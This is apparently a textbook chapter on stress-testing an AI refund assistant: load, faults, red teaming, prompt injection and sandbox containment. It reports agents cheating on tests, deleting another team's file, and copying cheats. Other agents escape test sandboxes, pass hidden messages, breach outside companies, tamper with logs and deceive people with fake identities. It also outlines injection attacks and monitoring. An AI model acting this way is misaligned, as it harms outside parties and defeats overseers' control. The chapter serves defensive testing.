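Throughput is the number of requests a system completes per second, and latency is the time one request takes. Average latency hides the slowest replies, so teams also set limits on tail latency, usually the 95th or 99th percentile. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) sent 16 requests a second to vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, two programs that run language models on servers. With vLLM, 95% of replies began within 22 milliseconds. TensorRT-LLM's 95th-percentile time was about nine times as long, and seven times its own median.

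Latency rises with load because requests have to queue. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, one server handles them one at a time, and service times vary randomly around an average. Then:

mean response time = mean service time / (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of time the server is busy. If the service time is one second, the mean response time is 2 seconds at 50% utilisation, 10 seconds at 90% and 20 seconds at 95%. The 99th percentile in this model is 4.6 times the mean, or 46 seconds at 90%. High utilisation also magnifies small slowdowns. If requests keep arriving at 0.9 per second, a longer prompt that adds 1% to the service time raises the mean response time from 10 to 11.1 seconds. On an idle server, the same change would add 0.01 seconds.

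According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), real model servers differ from this queue in at least three ways: service times depend on reply length, requests arrive in bursts, and a GPU works on many requests at once. More variable service times make the wait longer. At 90% utilisation, the mean response time is 5.5 seconds if every request takes exactly one second, but 23.5 seconds if service times average one second with a standard deviation of two seconds.

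Batching makes the biggest difference to performance under heavy load. At each step, the server produces one token for every request in the batch, and new requests can join between steps. Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, model the length of a step as a fixed time plus a small amount for each request. For a small Llama model on one H100 GPU, the fixed time is 6.7 milliseconds. With 1,000-token messages and 200-token replies, each request adds about 0.18 milliseconds. A request processed alone takes 1.4 seconds. In a batch of 50, each request takes 3.2 seconds, but the server completes about 16 requests per second instead of 0.7.

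In this model, requests wait only when the batch is full, so latency rises slowly over a wide range of loads and then jumps. The formula predicted the time between tokens with an average error of 5% for this model, but Ramani and Tantawi left out the runs closest to saturation, the ones a stress test targets. Memory can also run out before the batch is full. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) points out that a request takes up more memory as its reply grows, so a server may accept a request that fits now and run out of memory a few seconds later.

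Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, measured a sharp jump in response delay under load on one A100 GPU with three small models. The median time before a reply began was 91 milliseconds with 200 simulated users, 12 seconds with 500 and 18.5 seconds with 1,000. They tested no level between 200 and 500, so the delay could have started to rise sharply anywhere in that range. A team that needs to know its capacity should test more levels in the range where the delay jumps.

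### Running a load test

Each simulated user in that experiment waited for a reply before sending another request, which engineers call a closed-loop test. When the server slows down, the users send requests less often, so 500 users who each wait 12 seconds send at most about 42 requests per second. This is good enough for comparing two versions of a server, which was Olympio and colleagues' aim, but it makes an overload look milder than it would be with real customers, who keep arriving even when the server is slow.

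*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) recommends open-loop tests, which send requests on a schedule whether or not earlier ones have finished. The tests should use messages and replies of realistic length, run long enough to fill the server's memory, and report tail latency. Liu measures capacity as goodput, the throughput that meets the latency limits.

A stress test should go beyond the expected peak load. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a guide for engineers, advises raising the load until a component breaks, then lowering it to see whether the component recovers. A well-designed component degrades gracefully. It rejects the extra requests, or gives answers that take less computation, and still completes about as many requests as before. In a badly designed one, retries can make the overload worse. In Google's example, a server that can handle 10,000 requests per second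 receives 10,100 and rejects 100. Clients resend those a second later along with the new requests, so the server rejects 200, then 300. If servers start to crash and only 10% remain healthy, the load may have to fall to about 1,000 requests per second before the others can recover.

Suppose the refund assistant receives 20,000 requests on its worst day, with 15% of them in the busiest hour, or 50 per minute. The test plan requires the assistant to answer 99% of requests within 10 seconds at this rate, and to return to normal within five minutes of any overload. The team tests in a sandbox, with a mock payment service that responds as slowly as the real one. Each level of load lasts 30 minutes, which produces 1,500 requests at 50 per minute. Only 15 of these are slower than the 99th percentile, so a much shorter test would measure the slowest responses poorly.

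| Requests arriving per minute | First version: answered within 10 seconds, per minute | Revised version: answered within 10 seconds, per minute | Revised version: sent straight to a clerk, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 75 | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 74 | 25 |
| 50 again | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The first version of the assistant meets the latency limit at 50 requests per minute, but it never recovers from a load of 100 requests per minute. The shop has rented enough capacity for about 90 requests per minute, and its web page resends a message every 10 seconds until an answer arrives. Once the assistant falls behind, most of the messages it processes are duplicates. In the revised version, the page resends a message only once, after a random delay, and the assistant accepts at most 75 requests per minute.

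The remaining 25 per minute add up to 1,500 an hour for the clerks, so those customers may wait until the next day. The shop has to decide whether that wait is acceptable. Skipping the fraud check during a rush would shorten it, but the shop would then pay out on fraudulent claims. Google adds that code for handling overloads often fails when it is needed because it rarely runs, and suggests regularly running a few servers close to overload so that this code gets used.

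### Why load can change the answers

Heavy load can also change what a language model writes, so even at temperature zero the same message can get different replies at quiet and busy times. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. To save time, GPU programs split long sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

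In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified changing batch sizes as the main reason a language model can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. The calculation gives identical results if the whole batch is identical, even though the parallel parts of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed. The lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model.

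Batch size and hardware can affect a model's test scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of batch size, GPU type and number of GPUs. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the combinations was 9 percentage points on a 30-problem competition paper, but only 1 point on a 500-problem mathematics set. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all of the variation.

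Several groups have since tried to produce repeatable answers with less slowdown. LMSYS built the lab's method into SGLang, another program for running models, and reported an average slowdown of 34% in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that a single request needing repeatable output could slow down the others in its batch. In a batch of 11, it reduced total output from 931 to 415 tokens per second. They propose generating text at full speed and rechecking only the requests that need to be repeatable. Repeatable output is still a beta feature in vLLM, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. Most teams are therefore likely to test and release systems whose answers depend slightly on load.

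To measure the effect, the refund team can send the same 500 requests through a quiet system and again during the load test, then compare the recorded amounts, reasons and final decisions. Rounding should not make answers worse more often than it makes them better. It is a plausible explanation if 12 requests get worse and 11 get better, but if 25 get worse and 3 get better, the team should look for another cause, such as a time limit that cuts off long replies, or a fault that appears only at certain batch sizes, as one of Anthropic's 2025 bugs did. A shop that rents its model can't control the load on the supplier's servers, but it can repeat the comparison at different times of day.

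### Damaged, missing and shifted inputs

Values outside the possible range are the easiest bad inputs to test, because the right response is nearly always the same. A claim for −€40 or an order dated 2062 should go to a clerk. Missing values need more care, because if the order database is down and the code substitutes average values, every customer looks typical and the classifier may let most fraud through. The tester can blank out one column of the held-out set at a time and measure the share of fraud the classifier still catches.

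Damage to a message comes in degrees, so the tester should increase it in steps and plot the results. In this invented example, a program replaces a growing share of the characters in the same 1,000 messages:

| Characters replaced | Right reason recorded | Sent to a clerk as unclear | Wrong reason recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| 2% | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 84% | 7% | 9% |
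| 20% | 51% | 18% | 31% |

The assistant stops meeting its 94% criterion when somewhere between 5% and 10% of characters are wrong. That is a comfortable margin if 99% of real messages have fewer than 3% of their characters wrong. The last column is more worrying, because when a message is too garbled to read, the language model mostly assigns a reason anyway instead of sending the message to a clerk. The share sent to a clerk should rise with the damage, while the share of wrong reasons stays low.

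Shifted data contains valid values, but in a different mix from the training data. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of fraud and needlessly stops 5% of honest requests. A criminal group then discovers the shop, and fraudulent requests rise from 40 to 120 a day. Both rates could stay the same, and the classifier would still meet every criterion, but missed frauds would rise from 8 to 24 a day. To imitate a move into a new country, the team can train a classifier without data from one of its current countries and test it on that country's requests.

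### Equal scores, different behaviour

Shifted and damaged data can also reveal differences between models that look equally good on ordinary test data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers used during training. The resulting models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of damaged image, such as pixelated ones. They found similar effects in medical imaging and language processing.

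Two classifiers can score the same on held-out data but behave differently after release when the training data fits more than one rule. Suppose that most of a shop's past fraud came from new accounts with foreign delivery addresses. One classifier may learn to rely on the age of the account and another on the address, and both catch 82% of the held-out fraud. When the shop starts selling abroad, the classifier that relies on the address blocks honest foreign customers.

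Later research supports the finding, with some limits. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many models and found that those with higher held-out accuracy usually did better on shifted data too. The relation was weaker for some kinds of artificial damage and for tissue images from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues reported in 2022 that the relation was reversed on some real datasets. A large difference in held-out scores is therefore useful for predicting which model will cope better with unfamiliar data, but a tie is little help. The refund team could train its classifier five times with different random seeds and put all five versions through the same stress tests. It should also repeat those tests after every retraining, even if the held-out score hasn't changed.

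### Tools that fail

Fault injection means making one part of a system fail on purpose and observing the rest. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools. The program could replace a correct result with an error message, a wrong value, a long delay or no answer at all. It chose faults in the proportions they found in bug reports for public tools. They ran 25 tasks with two models and three harnesses, repeating each combination three times with and without faults.

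With faults, the average task-completion score, as rated by a judge model, fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. Yet 88% to 97% of runs still finished normally, so counting crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its score than the 20-billion-parameter model, although the experiment could not rule out a modest difference. Of the faults used, 91% were permanent once they started. Bug reports contain more lasting faults than temporary ones, so the experiment is a harsh test and doesn't predict performance under normal conditions.

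How well an agent copes with a faulty tool depends heavily on the kind of fault. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) record an agent's run with working tools, then repeat it with one tool response changed. They tested five agents on 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios for each type. On average, the agents passed 8.6 to 10 of the ten scenarios when a tool timed out, returned an error, refused permission or changed its format. They passed only 4.2 to 5.2 when the result was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. When asked for India's current population, three of the five reported an injected figure from the 2011 census as current. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but barely helped with out-of-date results.

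A tool can also report success without doing anything. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) injected this fault into an airline's booking system in *SSCBench*. The agent could discover it by reading the booking again, but some agents told the customer about the change before doing so. *SSCBench* warns against concluding from such a failure that the agent ignored the evidence. In one group of 44 runs in which an agent relied on false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point, the evidence came in time in only 17. To learn why an agent failed, a tester should record when the evidence became visible as well as whether the agent made the mistake.

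The refund team runs its own test in the sandbox, using 200 requests for each fault:

| Injected fault | Required result | Runs that met it |
|---|---|---|
| The order database doesn't answer | The request goes to a clerk | 200 |
| The payment service times out without paying | The reply doesn't say that the money is on its way | 188 |
| The payment service times out after paying | The customer gets exactly one payment | 0 |
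| The order database returns last week's data | The shop doesn't refund an item it refunded yesterday | 0 |

Ordinary code usually fails every time or not at all, so the two zeros suggest that the code is at fault. It repeats any payment that times out, and it never checks the date of the order data. The 12 failures in the second row are more likely to come from the language model, which writes the replies. To fix the double payments, the code can give each refund a number and reuse it when retrying, so that the payment service recognises the second attempt.

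Before counting a run as a pass, the team should check the log to confirm that the fault occurred. In 12% of the runs that Iannillo and colleagues set up to include a fault, the agent never encountered one, sometimes because it called no tools. One such agent did unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

Testers can grade severity here too. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) raises the chance of a fault at each tool step from 0 to 50%. If a refund takes four tool calls, a 10% chance per call affects 34% of requests and a 30% chance affects 76%. The system may send more requests to clerks as the chance rises, but it must make no wrong payments at any level.

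### Choosing the stresses

A stress test can only reveal weaknesses under the conditions that the tester chose. Iannillo and colleagues injected no truncated results, and only 9 of their 1,905 faults were temporary or intermittent, so their experiment provides almost no evidence about either. AgentCheck injects one fault at a time and would miss a failure that occurs only when the payment service is slow and the order data is old. The tester also chooses the severity scale. Random wrong letters poorly imitate speech recognition errors, which are real words that the customer never said.

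Past incidents and complaints are a good source of stresses to test, as is a list of the ways each outside service the system depends on could be slow, wrong or unresponsive. The team can also spend some testing time on random combinations. These tests don't show how often a condition will occur. The fault-injection test showed that the first version of the assistant pays twice whenever the payment service times out after paying. If that happens once in 10,000 payments, the shop will lose about one refund a week. If the payment service keeps timing out this way for an afternoon, the shop could lose hundreds.

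## Adversarial stress tests and the safety of the test environment

In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, people or programs play the attacker and search for inputs that make the system fail. This is needed because attackers choose what to send, whereas heavy load and garbled messages occur by chance. If one wording in a million makes the refund assistant pay for an item twice, a random sample of requests will almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster who finds it can use it from a hundred accounts in one afternoon.

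Let L(x) be the harm that results from input x. Ordinary tests estimate the average of L(x) over the requests customers normally send, while a red team looks for its maximum over every input an attacker could send. Testing more ordinary requests improves the estimate of the average but reveals little about the maximum. The maximum the team finds depends on which inputs it considers possible. For example, testers who may only type messages will not find a weakness in the code that reads attached receipts.

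### From a stated threat to adapted attacks

The team starts by writing down the threat. For the refund assistant, the threat might be a customer who tries to get money the shop doesn't owe. The plan then lists forbidden outcomes, such as a payment above the price of the order, a second payment for the same item, or a reply that reveals another customer's address. Each prohibition is an invariant, and a program can check the first two in the payment records.

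Next, the plan sets limits on the attacker's access, time and number of messages. The two testers get five customer accounts and can attach receipts and read the replies, but cannot see the code. They have three days and 2,000 messages per round. It is reasonable to show them the assistant's prompt even though a real fraudster wouldn't have it, because a fraudster has months to work out what it contains.

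The testers save every message, including the failures, and group the successes by cause before reporting them. Thirty-eight forbidden payments may come from one weakness. After the developers fix it, the testers attack again, this time knowing how the fix works:

| Round | Version | Attacks | Forbidden payments in 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | First set | 38 |
| 2 | With a filter for suspicious wording | First set, repeated | 0 |
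| 3 | With the same filter | Adapted to the filter | 21 |
| 4 | Code takes the price from the order record | Adapted to the new code | 0 |

A team that stopped after round 2 would have released a filter that recognised 38 old messages. The change in round 4 is stronger because the language model no longer supplies the amount, so no wording can raise that amount. The team must also repeat its ordinary tests after each fix. A filter that stopped every attack would still break the 5% limit if it raised the share of honest requests sent to a clerk from 4% to 7%.

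### People and programs as attackers

Experts are good at attacks that combine several weaknesses. A fraud investigator might notice that the assistant forgets a refund once the customer changes their email address, and a clerk will know which excuses people already try. Some companies also let the public test their systems. In October 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest for attacks on AI agents, with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

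Automated search can test more cases. A program writes a batch of messages, sends them to the assistant, scores the results and uses the best-scoring messages as a starting point for the next batch. The score should be graded. If it only records whether a wrong payment occurred, the first 5,000 messages may all score zero, leaving no basis for choosing which ones to build on. Scoring the difference between the recorded amount and the true price provides a way to rank them.

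Such a search exploits flaws in whatever produces the score. If a judge model produces it, the program may find messages that fool the judge without making the assistant misbehave, so a person should confirm each type of success. Searches also tend to return hundreds of versions of one attack, which is another reason to keep human testers.

### What a failed attack shows

When a red team finds nothing, it has shown only that this effort, with this access, found nothing. The number of attempts matters a great deal. In a contest that Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists for November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

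| Attempts | At 0.3% per attempt | At 11.4% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 11.4% |
| 15 | 4% | 84% |
| 100 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

If each adversarial message has a 0.3% chance of succeeding, a test team that sends 200 has a 55% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who sends 1,000 will probably succeed at least once.

Published attack success rates can vary widely with the number of attempts allowed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that attacks on the Nemotron model succeeded in 94.3% of cases over 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark for instructions hidden in outside content. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 17% per attempt would produce that figure.

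Attackers learn, and some are much better than others, so their attempts are not independent. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in its contests, an average of about 1,260 each. About 2.8% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance of success, 94% of people would have succeeded within their first hundred. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, ever did, with an average of 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but skill probably explains much of the gap. Two testers who find nothing in three days may be like the 74% who never succeeded.

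The test report should state how many people attacked the system, for how long, with how many attempts and with what access, because results for two versions are comparable only if testers put the same effort into attacking both.

### Hostile instructions in documents

An attacker can give an agent instructions by planting them in a document it reads, which testers call indirect prompt injection. A language model receives its real instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it may follow a planted sentence as if it were a real instruction. Dai and colleagues point out that this is more serious for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can act on the planted instruction by making a payment, changing a file or messaging an outside service. In 156 of the 157 open-source agent projects they examined, the agent could send data or trigger actions outside the project.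 Most of these projects had some form of approval or authorization, but few tested the full route from an untrusted document to an outside action.

To test that route, the refund team lists every place where outside text enters the assistant: customers' messages, receipts, tracking notes from the delivery company and product descriptions from other sellers. It then prepares 300 pairs of documents, identical except that one in each pair contains an instruction to do something harmless but easy to detect, such as adding a particular code to the order record. The version fails a pair if the code appears.

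The clean documents are as important as the altered ones, because an assistant that sends every receipt to a clerk would resist all 300 planted instructions without doing its job. The team should also test for delayed effects. If the assistant saves notes about each customer, an instruction in Monday's receipt may take effect on Thursday, and a test that ends with Monday's conversation will miss it.

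### Shortcuts that tempt an agent

An agent can also do harm without being attacked. One way is reward hacking, in which the agent passes the check on a task but defeats the task's purpose, for example by changing a test so that broken code passes. To look for reward hacking, testers give the agent an ordinary task with a shortcut available and record whether the agent takes it.

Gray Swan published results for 20 models in December 2026. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Faisal, the scenarios covered 11 environments and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%), so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain, but chance cannot explain the gap between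 the lowest and highest rates.

The broad definition of cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Some people would call that careless rather than dishonest. The harm to the other team is the same, but a buyer worried about faked test results would need a separate rate for tampering. The average also doesn't show which scenarios involved cheating. A score of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and in none of the other 24.

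The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating differently. It counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the stated scope of the task or if the rules explicitly prohibit it, so deleting the file counts only if the scope or the rules excluded it. AISI used a language model to search the records of its cybersecurity tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the search may miss cases. NIST had people confirm each successful cheat that its own search tool found, which removes false alarms but doesn't recover the cheats that the tool missed.

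A tester can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting the shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable cheats into computer tasks so that a program can record whether an agent used one, though the program may miss shortcuts nobody planted. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses shortcuts that arise more naturally, such as skipping a verification step or inferring an answer from nearby data. The lowest rate among its 13 models was 0%, but a model that took none of these shortcuts might still cheat in other ways.

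Asking an agent about its behaviour afterwards is less reliable than checking what it did. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in AISI's tests cheated, and that when AISI asked them about it, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that in some runs GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out. A model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested.

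Results for an agent working alone may not apply to a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any other agent's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

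A team whose agents share notes should test them both individually and in groups. Between runs, it should clear everything one agent can leave for another, including failed and rejected attempts. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI found a way to leave notes for each other, which nobody had planned for.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In July 2026 the agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published that August.

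The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through an OpenAI-hosted package service that did. Many test runs shared the same login to this service. Agents in supposedly separate runs left messages for one another there, then exploited unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

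The agents were mostly trying to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. Most agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. But they had read online that the scorer also checked how an agent found the flag, so they kept looking for a solution that would look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

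OpenAI had several chances to stop the run:

- **Late May:** one team saw an agent using the messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not learn what this meant.
- **June 27:** a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop.
- **July 5:** after the package service crashed, security staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They removed the shared login and blocked the known flaws, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.
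- **July 8:** agents were back on the internet by another route.
- **July 19:** a new alert led OpenAI to stop the active runs, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

OpenAI normally runs software that reads its models' written reasoning and raises alerts, but did not run it on these tests. The company calculates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would catch a different incident.

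*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view based on a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of that work describes how agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it and tried to tamper with logs.

### Breaches in outside testers' systems

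On August 5, Meta said that one of its models had breached another company during a test, the third such disclosure in recent weeks, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The test took place at Irregular, an independent testing firm, where a wrong setting gave the model internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw in an outside service. Meta learned of the breach from Irregular and promised a full retrospective, as Maundrill (2026) reports in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*.

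The day before, OpenAI had described two more incidents at outside testers. At Irregular, a wrong setting again connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. At AISI, staff noticed unusual data leaving their research systems during a routine cybersecurity test. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that the agents there had created fake human identities and used them to deceive people. In late July, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had left a test and breached three companies.

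The problem may also have started earlier than the companies' accounts suggest. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports traces on a public web-scanning service of agents getting around internet restrictions from at least March 6. It links some of this activity to agents previously attributed to OpenAI. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the agents may have been looking up health statistics and other data for an evaluation, in which case even harmless research tasks need containment.

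Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue", and a security adviser whom Maundrill quotes stresses that people had given the AI its tools, its objective and its internet access. That is a fair description of the tests at Irregular, where a setting was wrong, but it fits OpenAI's case less well, because the agents there broke through controls that were switched on. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the normal ChatGPT harness and system prompt. A test that removes such protections to measure a model's full ability therefore needs stronger containment than the product does.

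### Checks before the first run

**Network isolation.** The sandbox should have no outside connection by default, because every exception is a possible way out. The refund team can install the software its agents need beforehand, so the sandbox doesn't need a package service. One security executive quoted in The Stack considered the agents' access to such a service entirely unnecessary. Before the run, a tester tries to reach a public address from inside the sandbox, both directly and through each permitted service, then writes a file in one run and tries to read it from another. Every attempt to connect or to read the file must fail. The tester should repeat these checks after every change of settings, because a single wrong setting was enough to break isolation at Irregular. OpenAI now plans to have AI agents attack its isolation continuously.

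**Dummy credentials.** No password or key in the sandbox should work outside it. The refund assistant gets a payment key that the real payment service rejects, and someone checks this before the test. Each run should have its own login, so that agents cannot exchange messages through a shared account and staff can trace every action to one run. The sandbox still needs to be isolated, because agents may find real credentials elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did when they found other people's on the public internet.

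The test log must be outside the agent's reach, and a person or program must read it during the run. Some of the agents that Majid and colleagues traced left records that were erased or inaccessible, so nobody could rule out from public data that those agents had reached sensitive information. A useful drill is to deliberately make a harmless but forbidden connection and time how long someone takes to react.

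The plan should include a stop rule that lists events that end the run automatically, such as any connection to an unapproved address or any use of a credential that the team didn't supply. Less clear alerts need a deadline. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even that may be too slow, because an automated search that sends 100 messages a minute would send another 3,000 in that time.

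The team also has to reassess the risk during a long test. Daniel Alabi, an engineering researcher quoted by Ramesh (2026) in *When the sandbox won't hold*, criticised OpenAI for relying on an assessment from the start of the test, and argued for a new assessment each time an agent acquires a new capability. It also helps to limit the time for each task and to let the agent report, without losing marks, that a task is impossible.

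Each test must have a **named owner**, one person with the authority to stop the run, and a deputy for nights and weekends. Everyone involved must know who the owner is. If an outside firm runs the test, the contract should name an owner on each side and say how quickly the firm must report a breach. Any restart requires the owner's approval, a written explanation of what went wrong and a repeat of the isolation checks. At OpenAI, the agents regained internet access one day after testing resumed.

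## User acceptance testing

User acceptance testing checks whether a system helps its intended users do their job where they work. In earlier stages, testers compared the refund assistant's outputs with rules, labels and payment records. In this stage, clerks and customers use the assistant while the team watches. A clerk may find a correct fraud score useless because the screen doesn't show what made the request suspicious.

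### Running the test

The team first looks for testers who resemble the future users. The shop needs both new and experienced clerks, and the customers who test the system should include Polish speakers, people with old phones and people who rarely buy online. Developers are poor testers here because they know the system too well to get lost in it. Simulated users can't replace real ones because they are too similar to each other and too easy to serve. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients from 17 models with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real people, and neither larger models nor different prompts removed the gap.

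The tasks should come from the users' work. Someone can spend a morning beside the clerks, collect real cases (including awkward ones) and remove the customers' names. Each task describes a situation, such as "Your kettle arrived cracked and you want your money back." An instruction to click on "Refund" and enter the order number would hide any trouble testers have finding the button. Ten minutes at the end for testers to do whatever they like are also useful, since they may reveal uses that nobody planned for, such as pasting in a complaint about a rude courier and asking the assistant to write the reply.

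During the session, the observer doesn't coach. If a tester asks what to do next, the observer asks what the tester would do at home. If the tester makes no progress for an agreed time, such as three minutes, the observer marks the task as failed and then helps. The notes should cover errors, times and workarounds as well as opinions, because people often don't mention their workarounds. A clerk who copies every order number onto paper because the next screen loses it may still rate the system 5 out of 5.

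Someone who will depend on the system, such as the head of the clerks, then compares the results with criteria that everyone agreed before the first session. In this invented example, 20 customers and 12 clerks took part:

| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 18 of 20 customers finish without help | 19 finished | Pass |
| No customer wrongly believes that the shop has paid | 3 believed it while their requests were waiting for a clerk | Fail |
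| Clerks take no longer per request than now (median 4 minutes) | 5 minutes | Fail |
| At least 9 of 12 clerks want to keep the assistant | 11 want to keep it | Pass |

Nearly all the clerks like the system, although it makes them slower. That may be reasonable if their decisions have improved, but the shop should check whether they have before accepting the slowdown. The team should also write a clearer message to fix the misunderstanding about payment, and test it on different customers, because the first 20 now know how the assistant works.

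### Alpha, beta and contractual acceptance

In an alpha test, people try the product at the developer's own site before outside customers receive it. In a beta test, customers use it in their own setting, with their own data and equipment, and report what goes wrong. Some companies also call an early trial with outside volunteers an "alpha".

Many developers have their own staff use a product in their daily work. This is cheap and can go on for months, but staff are unusual users because they know what the product is supposed to do. They may also use a different build from the public, as some of Anthropic's staff did while Claude Code had a bug in stale sessions.

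In contractual acceptance testing, the buyer checks that the product meets the terms of the contract. Buyers of machinery often test it once at the factory and again after installation. Testing in both places also makes sense for a machine-learning system, because a product can reach the promised accuracy on the supplier's test data and still not work in the buyer's office. A careful contract therefore specifies the users, tasks and setting of the acceptance test as well as the accuracy.

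### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is a retinal disease that can cause blindness if doctors find it too late. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and a result could take ten weeks. A Google model detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review.

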